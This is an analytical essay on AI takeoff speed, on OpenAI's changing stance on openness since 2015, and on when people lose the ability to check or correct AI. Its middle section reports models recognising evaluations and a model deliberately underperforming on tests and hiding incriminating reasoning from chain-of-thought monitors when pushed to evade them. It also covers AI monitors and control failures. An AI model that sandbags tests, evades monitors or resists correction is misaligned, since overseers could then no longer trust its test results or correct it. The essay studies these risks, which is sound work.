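# Whether many comparable AI systems can exist through a gradual or a sudden takeoff

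## The 2015 argument over giving everyone AI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders proposed to make artificial intelligence safer by giving it to everyone. They reasoned that if many people had AI systems, no single person or machine could dominate the rest. Critics answered that the plan could work only if AI improved slowly enough. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability a *takeoff*. A gradual takeoff would last years or longer, and several systems of similar ability might exist side by side while people learn to manage them. A sudden takeoff would last months or less and could end before anyone had learned much. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, people were disputing what its plan would achieve in each case.

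The journalist Steven Levy interviewed OpenAI's two co-chairs, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX and Sam Altman of the startup investor Y Combinator. Levy's opening paragraph, which P2P Foundation's *Open AI* reproduces, says the venture has pledges of more than a billion dollars and "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free". Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* and attacked Musk and Altman's reasoning.

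Musk told Levy that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Altman replied that people already protect themselves against Dr. Evil, because most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

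Alexander objected that the founders spoke of "using" superintelligence as if it were a microwave. If Dr. Evil really could use one, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because a usable level of control over the first superintelligence is more than anyone has a right to expect. He replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he tests his system for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an unfair lead, but he loses that lead if the research is published. His team may work out the basic principles and wisely wait, but once those principles are on the internet,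 Dr. Amoral can run them on his own supercomputer. The most careless person in the world then determines how fast AI is developed.

The essay opens with a parable that makes the same point. In 1920, a group of elites fears that one nation will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world, so they try to prevent that monopoly. Their physicists find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from parts of a Model T engine, but a bomb built slightly wrong explodes and destroys the hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The parable assumes that one household's mistake can destroy half the world and that careful households can do nothing about it. Altman's answer to Levy assumed instead that a bad actor does limited harm at first and that the others then stop him. Which assumption fits AI depends largely on how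 fast a single system can outpace the other systems and the people watching it, a question Alexander took up next.

### Gradual and hard takeoff

If AI "saunters lazily" from below human level to above it, Alexander wrote, there will probably be many AIs of more or less equal ability, and people can adjust them until they cooperate. The remaining worry is who controls them, and there OpenAI's model "makes the most sense". A *hard takeoff*, his term for the sudden kind, is a jump in what AI can do for a given amount of research progress. His illustration is an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January that by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. In that case he saw "no point in ensuring that everyone has their own AIs". Too little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point where events become too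 confusing to model and nobody "has" the AIs at all. (Later writers have tried to measure this interval more exactly.)

He gave several reasons to take a sudden takeoff seriously. Evolution needed twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only some tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On a scale of intelligence by evolutionary effort, with nematodes at 1 and modern humans at 100, he would put *Homo erectus* at 99.9, so nearly all the differences of practical interest fall within the last tenth of a point. He also suspected that the hard design work is finished well below the human level, and that the remaining limits are physical ones, such as the size of skull that can fit through a birth canal. A programmer who had built an AI as intelligent as a cow might then reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and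 superintelligence by simulating ten times as many again.

These analogies make a sudden takeoff conceivable but don't establish how likely it is. Humans got from spears to nuclear weapons largely because many people accumulated knowledge over many generations, while their brains changed little, so the example is weaker evidence about the returns to a slightly better brain than Alexander needed. His conjecture about adding neurons is his stronger reason because it concerns engineering, but in 2015 he had no measurements to support it.

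Alexander took the sudden picture from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary. A world is *multipolar* if it has several comparable powers, whether AI systems or the people who hold them, and *unipolar* if one power dominates. In the extreme case, that power is what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order that no rival can overrule. Alexander's essay begins with the one-world government that H. G. Wells hoped atomic weapons would bring about, which would count as a singleton, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or a machine. A power can become a singleton through a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chooses. Altman's single AI would have had such a lead, and he and Musk wanted a multipolar world to prevent that.

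The founders spoke of "open source", whereas most of the present argument concerns *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose developer has published them. Anyone can then download, inspect, modify and run it, according to an industry letter printed in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). An open-source model also comes with its software and development process, so that others can reproduce it, while the developer of an open-weight model keeps those private, according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026). Publishing only the weights therefore teaches outsiders less about the method, but it means Dr. Amoral doesn't have to train a model himself. He can go straight to *fine-tuning*, further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Alexander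 used the word loosely, for adjusting an AI until it cooperates, but fine-tuning can make a model less cooperative equally well.

### The premises

The case for giving everyone AI, put together from what Altman told Levy and what Alexander conceded to him, has four premises:

1. When AI improves gradually, many systems of comparable ability exist at each stage.
2. People have time to test and tune those systems until they cooperate.
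3. People therefore hold the systems, in the sense that each system does what its holder wants.
4. Well-meaning holders outnumber the rest, and their systems together contain the few in bad hands.

If all four are true, spreading AI widely is safer than leaving it with one company. A sudden takeoff leaves no time for testing and tuning, and so no reason to think that anyone controls the systems. Sharing might still produce many AIs, since everyone who downloads the same program starts from the same point, and most people would still be well-meaning. But their good intentions would no longer affect what the machines do, so Altman's comparison with humanity's collective force would no longer apply.

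The argument is less secure than it looks even if takeoff is gradual. Developers may have time to tune a system and still fail. A majority of good people with AI can contain a bad minority only if defence is not much harder than attack, a condition that neither Altman nor Alexander examined. The argument's first claim has the least support. Alexander wrote that gradual progress will "probably" leave many systems about equally advanced, but he gave no reason and moved on to the sudden case, which interested him more. In a slow takeoff the best system improves slowly, but the others could still be far behind it. Suppose that a takeoff lasts ten years and one developer stays two years ahead throughout. Whether its rivals have comparable systems depends on how much systems improve in two years, which can't be determined from the length of the takeoff alone.

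The closest thing to evidence for the premise comes later in the Slate Star Codex essay, where Alexander uses it for another purpose. Microsoft once looked like a permanent monopolist, but then Apple and Google outcompeted it, Linux offered a free alternative, and pirates put each new version of Windows online. The United States had the atomic bomb alone for a while, but failed to press its advantage and let the Russians steal the schematics. Both monopolies eroded over years, much as the premise requires. But these are two hand-picked cases, and neither Windows nor the bomb did much to speed up the development of its successor. AI can do this, which could let a leader keep or widen its lead. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same connection as Alexander, saying that a slow, continuous takeoff "likely" means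 more actors and wider proliferation than one laboratory suddenly jumping ahead. The post counts this as a drawback of a slow takeoff, whereas Musk and Altman had counted it as the source of safety.

### Speed and control as separate variables

Alexander summed up his view twice, each time combining takeoff speed with the difficulty of control. He associated the risk of openness with hard takeoffs and difficult control problems, and its benefit with slow takeoffs and no control problems. Neither summary covers a hard takeoff without control problems or a slow takeoff with difficult ones.

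| | Control is easy | Control is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual takeoff** | Open release stops any one holder from gaining too much power through sole possession. | Careless developers can run each published advance at once. Failures may show up first in weaker systems, which leaves time to respond. |
| **Sudden takeoff** | Open release gives ill-meaning users, along with everyone else, a tool that might overpower a state before it reacts. | Open release lets whoever skips the testing start a takeoff that nobody controls. The number of holders makes no difference. |

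The entry for a gradual takeoff with difficult control is inferred from the story of Dr. Amoral, because Alexander did not discuss that combination separately. The race in his story requires only that safety work takes time and that a rival can copy everyone else's results, so it would happen at any takeoff speed. A gradual takeoff adds a chance to catch Dr. Amoral's mistakes while they are small, but how much that helps depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones.

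The speed of takeoff and the difficulty of control are also less independent than a table suggests. Alexander argued that if AI went quickly from cow-level to superhuman, tests on the cow-level system would reveal little about the later one, because "superhumans have a lot more ways to cause trouble than cows do". A sudden takeoff thus makes the worst combination of the two more likely, because it makes control harder even if the underlying technical problem is the same. Anyone who thinks control is easy has to explain why it would stay easy when there is time for only one round of tests.

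The essay's sharpest argument concerns a sudden takeoff in which AI is easy to control. Alexander asked what exactly the founders feared from a monopoly. If AI improves slowly, competitors catch up, and a government will probably act when it sees a company growing, say, a quarter as powerful as itself. An AI's owner could overpower the state only if the AI became strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone could respond, which is a fast takeoff. The monopoly that would justify giving AI away is therefore a serious danger mainly in a fast takeoff, where Alexander thought giving it away would not help. If a system could gain that much power that quickly and still obey its owner, then Dr. Evil is a real problem after all and "we shouldn't be giving him all our research".

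Musk and Altman could have replied that, in that same world, a single obedient superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that releasing AI to everyone at once might be the only way to prevent this. The disagreement then depends on whether a general release would produce a standoff or a scramble in which the first to act wins. It also depends on how much to trust governments, whose readiness to break up an AI monopoly Alexander inferred from their treatment of Microsoft. Alexander also made a value judgement that not everyone will share. He thought rule by a corporation with a superintelligence would be bad, but that it did not "weigh on the same scale" as the likely destruction of the human race.

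### OpenAI's changes of position

The founders read the essay. On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to it, warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes his reply, along with other emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's own posts.

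Sutskever accepted the argument. He wrote that publishing everything would be dangerous in a hard takeoff if safe AI took more work than unsafe AI, because "someone unscrupulous" with enough computing hardware could then easily make the unsafe kind. He added that as AI gets closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

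Alexander had mentioned Dr. Amoral's supercomputer only in passing, but Sutskever made hardware a condition of the danger. Hardware also matters to the founders' plan, because identical blueprints do not yield comparable systems when one party can run them on a hundred times as many machines. Publication alone would therefore not produce the many equals that Altman had described to Levy. Sutskever's remedy, becoming less open as AI gets closer, depends on a takeoff gradual enough for a laboratory to see it coming. In Alexander's month-long takeoff, the warning would come very late, and the laboratory might already have published the principles that matter.

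The private plan had also never been as open as the interview made it sound. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk about creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In the same email he expected continuing discussion of what to open-source and what to hold back. That November, in an email that OpenAI later published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted answers for a magazine's fact checker. According to the draft in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, many agents with "about the same capabilities" could hold any one bad actor in check, but it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. When OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's lawsuit, the main text of its post quoted the lines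 on being less open and Musk's "Yup", but omitted the sentence about a hard takeoff that gave Sutskever's reason.

OpenAI's public position changed in stages. The mission statement in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, still included building AI "as part of a larger community" and sharing openly. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It also worried that the late stage of development might become a race without time for precautions. If a careful, value-aligned project came close to success first, with for instance a better-than-even chance within two years, OpenAI said it would stop competing and help that project. This policy responds to the Dr. Amoral problem, but it runs against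 the reasoning of 2015 because it would reduce the number of separate projects near the end of the race.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made speed an explicit concern in 2023. The company now preferred a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, over a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, and OpenAI thought a slower takeoff "easier to make safe". It still listed open-sourcing, along with paid access to its models, among the ways to promote the use of AI, and still expected wide access to decentralise power. But it added that AI able to accelerate its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. If so, the premises of the 2015 argument would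 hold at first but fail in those final stages, when the systems were most dangerous.

A copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on LessWrong includes OpenAI's own two-by-two scheme, which pairs takeoff speed with the date AGI arrives instead of with the difficulty of control. Many at the company thought an early arrival and a slow takeoff would be the safest combination, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of existing hardware that a new method could exploit all at once. This reasoning favours moving quickly now to move slowly later, which suits a company that is already moving quickly. Alexander's response, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, begins by imagining an ExxonMobil statement that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

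OpenAI has since come to expect gradual progress as well as prefer it. The Decoder reports that the company sees the development of AGI as a continuous process of incremental improvements and plans to learn safety from experience with present systems. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He calls this "a misplaced worry" but says it led to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt to each. Altman acknowledges that this strategy needs time between the steps. GPT-2 did little harm, but that is weak evidence about far more capable models, and he does not use it to argue for releasing their weights.

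OpenAI's present policy on open release is mixed. In August 2025 it released its strongest open-weight models up to that time. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published with them, called the choice between open and closed a false one and said that both were needed. It argued largely from American influence and wider access, and did not use the old argument that many AIs would restrain one another. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI was not among the 25 signatories reported on 24 July in Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), but it was among the 32 listed a day later in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories conceded that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Five weeks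 later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that the model required stronger safeguards for release, and a developer can maintain safeguards on a model's use only while it keeps the weights.

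In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still used the language of 2015. They wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", and set the goal of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. But a personal AGI that runs on one company's servers differs from the arrangement Altman described to Levy. It could let billions of people use AI while a single developer decides how the system behaves and who may keep using it. The argument that AIs will check one another needs the systems to be independent, and there could be very few independent systems even with billions of users.

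On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Altman called for limits on the technology itself. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", he wrote in a post reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with proof that they can still monitor what their systems do. According to Arab48's *لحماية مستقبل البشرية* (2026), the company's reason was that systems far beyond human understanding may be hard to control even if their behaviour accords with human goals. This is close to Alexander's point at which events become too confusing to model, but he had treated the speed of approach as a given, while OpenAI now proposes that developers set it by agreement.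 They would have to agree because a company that waits alone falls behind. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors when it paused training and evaluation of its most advanced models in September, and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether those competitors kept to similar standards.

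## From the first useful AI to AI that people cannot model

Alexander's objection depends on how much time passes between the first useful AI and the point where events become too confusing to model, but he dated neither end. Without those dates, it is unclear whether the interval is long or short, or whether it has begun. Each end has several reasonable dates, and some choices shorten the interval from years to months.

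### When the interval begins

Alexander must have used "the first useful AI" to mean AI that is useful for OpenAI's plan, which has to teach people how to manage its successors and give its holder some protection against other holders. Programs that are useful in the ordinary sense already existed when he wrote. Slate Star Codex mentions chess computers, which anyone can use and nobody fears, and Google Maps, which tens of millions of people test every day by relying on it. If the interval began with either program, it has already lasted decades, and Alexander had no reason to worry about its length.

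ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fits half of this description. It let the public and OpenAI see how a general language model goes wrong. But it answered questions and left any action to the user, so having it did little to protect anyone from others.

Coding agents, which carry out multi-step programming jobs by themselves, are a better fit. They came into wide use during 2025, though there is no clear date even within a single firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of code changes that the company attributed to AI rose from near zero to about 90%, most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The developers had been using Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, since July. The company paid for unlimited use of AI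 tools, so most firms probably made the change later.

Of the candidates, AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest to assign a date. In a 2023 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supposed for the sake of argument that Codex, an early programming assistant, did 1% of the work of creating a new AI. A threshold that low would put the start at about the time of ChatGPT. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, has a much higher threshold. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder" that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. In December 2025, the forecasters thought AI was probably speeding up research already, but they could not say by how much.

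Studies of ordinary programming also give conflicting results. He and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made developers 21 to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and a field study in which it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. At the company they followed, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. When AI starts to "speed up" research therefore depends on the task, the workers' experience with the tools, and how large a gain counts as a speedup.

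Suppose that people lose the ability to model the leading AI systems at the end of 2028. The takeoff will have lasted six years if we count from ChatGPT, three and a half years if we count from the middle of 2025, and nine months if we count from an Automated Coder that arrives in March 2028. It would be gradual if we use either of the first two starting dates and sudden if we use the third.

The coding agents of 2025 are the best starting point for judging OpenAI's plan. They act on computers and networks, so their failures resemble the ones people would need to prevent in stronger systems. Measuring the period only from when AI has automated research would leave out the years in which learning is easiest. There is a weaker but reasonable case for starting with ChatGPT, since developers learned much about tuning models from it. Starting there adds a little over two and a half years to a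 length counted from mid-2025.

### When the interval ends

Alexander wrote that "things" become too confusing to model. He could have meant the AI systems or the situation they create, and people might lose track of either one first. Many companies and states could each run systems that they understand well, while the combined effect on markets, weapons and politics changes faster than anyone can follow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes such a world, in which governments and courts would have to settle major questions far faster than their procedures allow. Conversely, a laboratory might keep one incomprehensible system sealed off while life outside continued as before.

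The moment when people can no longer model the whole situation is a poor end point by itself, because they have never modelled it well, even without superintelligence. Most economists, for example, failed to foresee the financial crisis of 2008. Anyone who uses this end point has to say how much worse than usual the confusion must become. A workable threshold might be when institutions can no longer respond to one change before the next arrives, but that depends as much on the institutions as on AI. A clearer end point is when people can no longer model the AI systems themselves, though they could lose track of the whole situation sooner.

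Modelling a system involves predicting what it will do, checking what it has done and correcting it when it goes wrong. A person can lack one of these abilities and still have the others. For example, a club player facing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. Yet he can predict with near certainty that it will win. He can also check its play, since he knows the rules and recognises checkmate, and he can switch it off. He lacks only the ability to predict its play in detail, and he can use the program safely without it.

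The club player can predict the result of a chess game because the rules define winning, whereas people have to find out what a general AI system is aiming at. If they are wrong about its aim, the same reasoning implies that it will succeed at something they don't want. The prediction also requires a gap in strength, because the club player can't predict even the result when two equally strong programs play each other. In this respect, a world of comparable AI systems would be harder to predict than a world with one dominant system whose aims people knew, which complicates the safety case for having many systems.

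People can also lose the ability to check an AI system and the ability to correct it at different times. A company might see that its system is misbehaving but be unable to stop it, because the system resists or because outsiders have copies of the weights. Or the company might be able to turn the system off but not know that it should. In Alexander's example, Google Maps occasionally tells people to drive off a cliff, and Google patches the program. Google can fix the error because someone notices it and the program doesn't prevent the repair. Alexander warned that an AI more powerful than its makers might prevent such a repair.

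The interval therefore ends when people can no longer check the most capable systems or can no longer correct them, whichever happens first. Losing the ability to predict the systems in detail does not end it, as the example of the chess player shows. People still need to predict in broad terms what a system will do when its actions cannot be undone, because checking afterwards is too late. For example, if a system might release a pathogen, people need good reason to believe beforehand that it won't.

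### How well people can predict, check and correct AI now

Developers predict a model's behaviour mainly by testing it before release. This works only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests, and a model that recognises tests might not. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and had the models sort them. The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against a human baseline of 0.92, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Current models are much more capable, so they can probably recognise tests better than these figures suggest. However, recognising a test makes its results misleading only if the model then behaves differently, which it might not.

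OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model could deliberately do badly in tests without detection when evaluators pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra generally behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The first finding makes the second less reassuring, because a good record is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model could control how it appears. However, OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to evade, so it is little evidence of whether Astra would do so unprompted.

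One way to check a model is to read its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI reported a decline here too. Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its chain of thought, and less often includes anything incriminating there. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Gizmodo noted that several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

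The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried more about Astra's successors. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. The experts did not necessarily blame this design for Astra's results, but they expected other companies to copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist that "others might" go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If these fears are right, people could lose a way of checking models because of a design chosen for efficiency, without any great leap in the models' ability. The length of the interval would then depend partly on what developers choose to build, and competition would push them to shorten it.

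People can also lose the ability to check work simply because they run out of time. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling finished code changes per engineer within a year. The engineers had come close by April 2026, when each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Yet engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards or have to make more repairs.

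That record may be flat because the AI's code was about as good as the code it replaced, or because the automated reviewers caught what people missed. But engineers reverse a change only after someone has found a fault in it, so the record would also be flat if faults were accumulating unnoticed. The study does show that people can give up much of their checking while they can still understand the work. The reviewers had too much code to check, and nothing in the study suggests that it was too hard for them to understand.

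In mathematics, by contrast, people can check some work without understanding it. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to an AI system, which Quartz (2026) identifies as Astra. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. Each result came with a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer program verify every step. Anyone who skips a step in Lean has to mark the gap with the word "sorry", and Quartz found no such gaps in the published proofs.

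noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that such a certificate lets a reader trust the proof checker instead of the model. Someone must still decide whether the theorem's formal statement expresses the question that mathematicians meant to ask. The checker also cannot determine whether a proof is original or who deserves credit for its ideas. Mathematicians who examined one of Astra's proofs told Scientific American that its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's announcement had not appeared to acknowledge. They learned this by reading the proof. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary", so in this case the experts could understand the work as well as verify it.

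In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from another unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians would need a long time to read 722 papers closely. When a paper has a formal proof, a program can check the reasoning, so people only need to study the statements. This solves most of the problem that overwhelmed the code reviewers.

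Machine-checked proof depends on stating exactly what counts as success. A mathematician can do that for a theorem, and a programmer can sometimes do it for a piece of code. Nobody knows how to state formally that a business plan is honest, or that an AI system will not turn against its owner. Machine-checked proof can therefore let people check superhuman mathematics for a long time without helping with the behaviour that worried Alexander.

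The evidence on correction is more encouraging. OpenAI changed Astra's training at several stages, from the initial data to the grading of its answers, and flags for serious misbehaviour fell by about half. The company can also make the model more cautious with users it considers risky. So far, then, a developer that holds the weights can change how its most capable model behaves. But OpenAI's only evidence that its corrections worked comes from tests and monitoring, which could show the same drop if a correction targeted the wrong fault or only taught the model to hide the fault.

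### Whether people need to understand the systems they use

People rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how they work, and people use ChatGPT even though no engineer can explain in detail how its network produced a given sentence. The interval between the first useful AI and AI that people cannot model therefore can't end when people stop understanding how AI works, because they already lacked that understanding when the first useful AI appeared.

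This is a good objection to any definition that requires understanding, but it does not show that people can do without checking and correction. Patients can safely take a drug that nobody understands because researchers tested it on other patients first and doctors can withdraw it. The drug also works the same way in a trial as it does afterwards. People have no such assurance about an AI system that recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, however long its record of good results.

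A more hopeful argument is that AI can do the checking. It already does some of this work. The software company uses automated reviewers, and OpenAI now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools. If the checkers improve as quickly as the systems they watch, people could keep control long after they would have fallen behind on their own, and the interval would be longer even in a rapid takeoff. Forethought also thinks AI could improve society's collective understanding, but warns that AI could distort it instead.

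People also need a way to check the checkers. They can trust Lean because its core is far simpler than the model whose work it verifies, and experts can inspect it directly. An AI monitor, however, is a neural network as opaque as the one it checks. A much weaker monitor may miss important problems, and an equally strong one from the same developer may have the same faults. A monitor of comparable ability from an independent developer would be better. So although Alexander expected comparable systems to exist only if the interval was long, their existence could also help to lengthen it.

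OpenAI described the computing cost of its AI monitoring as significant, and a company that is behind in a race has a strong incentive to save that money. People may also respond too slowly, because a monitor may raise an alarm within a second while a person takes hours to decide what to do. The developer can let the monitor act alone, but then people have handed over correction as well as checking. AI assistance lengthens the interval only while people have grounds for trusting the checkers and time to act on what they find.

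### Other measures of takeoff

Most researchers who write about takeoff speed use other measures. Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). Even Alexander's example of a sudden takeoff, in which an AI goes from cow to ring-builder in a month, is too long for Bostrom's fast category unless the AI spends most of that month below human level.

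Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives it as his summary of the gradual view, which predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so people would see an extraordinary boom before growth became explosive. Anyone with reliable statistics can apply the test, but a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage before its systems had raised world output much.

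Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes the same weakness and measures what AI could do instead of its effect on the economy so far. Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. He calls the 20% threshold "fairly arbitrary", but reasons that a single isolated success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. His period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so two researchers who expect the same course of events could report very different takeoff speeds.

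The AI Futures Project divides the process into milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher follows the Automated Coder and can do all the work of AI research, making human researchers obsolete. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence, which at virtually every cognitive task must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. This definition makes "far beyond human ability" more precise, but it assumes that such gaps can be measured on a single scale.

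Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" too slippery, so she looks at physical technology instead. She imagines AI that automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at the old human rate those fields would make in each calendar year. In a fast takeoff, centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or even days of a godlike AI. In a slow one, the world becomes unrecognisable over a period of years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, which would be no takeoff at all.

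These measures can diverge widely, as in this invented example. In January 2030 the first useful agents appear, and AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder arrives in January 2033. In July 2034 people can no longer verify the leading systems' work, even with help, and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that September. AI matches human professionals at every cognitive task in January 2035 and becomes superintelligent that June. By the end of 2035, physical technology has advanced as much as it would have in two centuries at the old rate. World output doubles between the start of 2031 and the end of 2034, and doubles again during 2036.

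| Measure | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The interval | First useful AI to the loss of checking or correction | Four and a half years: gradual |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Five months: sudden, though "moderate" in his own terms |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of world output and the first one-year doubling | The four-year doubling comes first: gradual |
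| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate | Five years: gradual |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder, or Superhuman AI Researcher, to superintelligence | Two years and five months from the coder: gradual. Nine months from the researcher: sudden |
| Cotra | Years of progress in physical technology per calendar year | Two centuries within a year: sudden |

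In this example, the interval ends six months before AI reaches human level, which is when Bostrom starts measuring takeoff. A slow passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would not have helped, because people had already lost the ability to check the systems. AI might also reach superintelligence while good monitors and formal proofs still kept people in control. Evidence about one of these measures is therefore relevant to OpenAI's plan only if an argument connects it to what people can check and correct.

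Speed also differs from continuity, though much of the older debate treated them as the same. Progress is continuous if it contains no jumps, but continuous progress can be very fast. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the points a millimetre away. He offered his essay as penance for having called such a takeoff "slow". He added that a slow takeoff is in one sense faster, because AI is more capable at each moment before the end than it would be if all the progress came in one late jump.

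His 2015 essay contains the same confusion, since it defines a hard takeoff as a jump relative to research progress but gives a calendar month as its example. If AI speeds up research enough, a decade's worth could fit into that month, even if ability rises smoothly with each unit of research. Smooth progress would let people extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones with more confidence, but they would have only a month to use what they learned.

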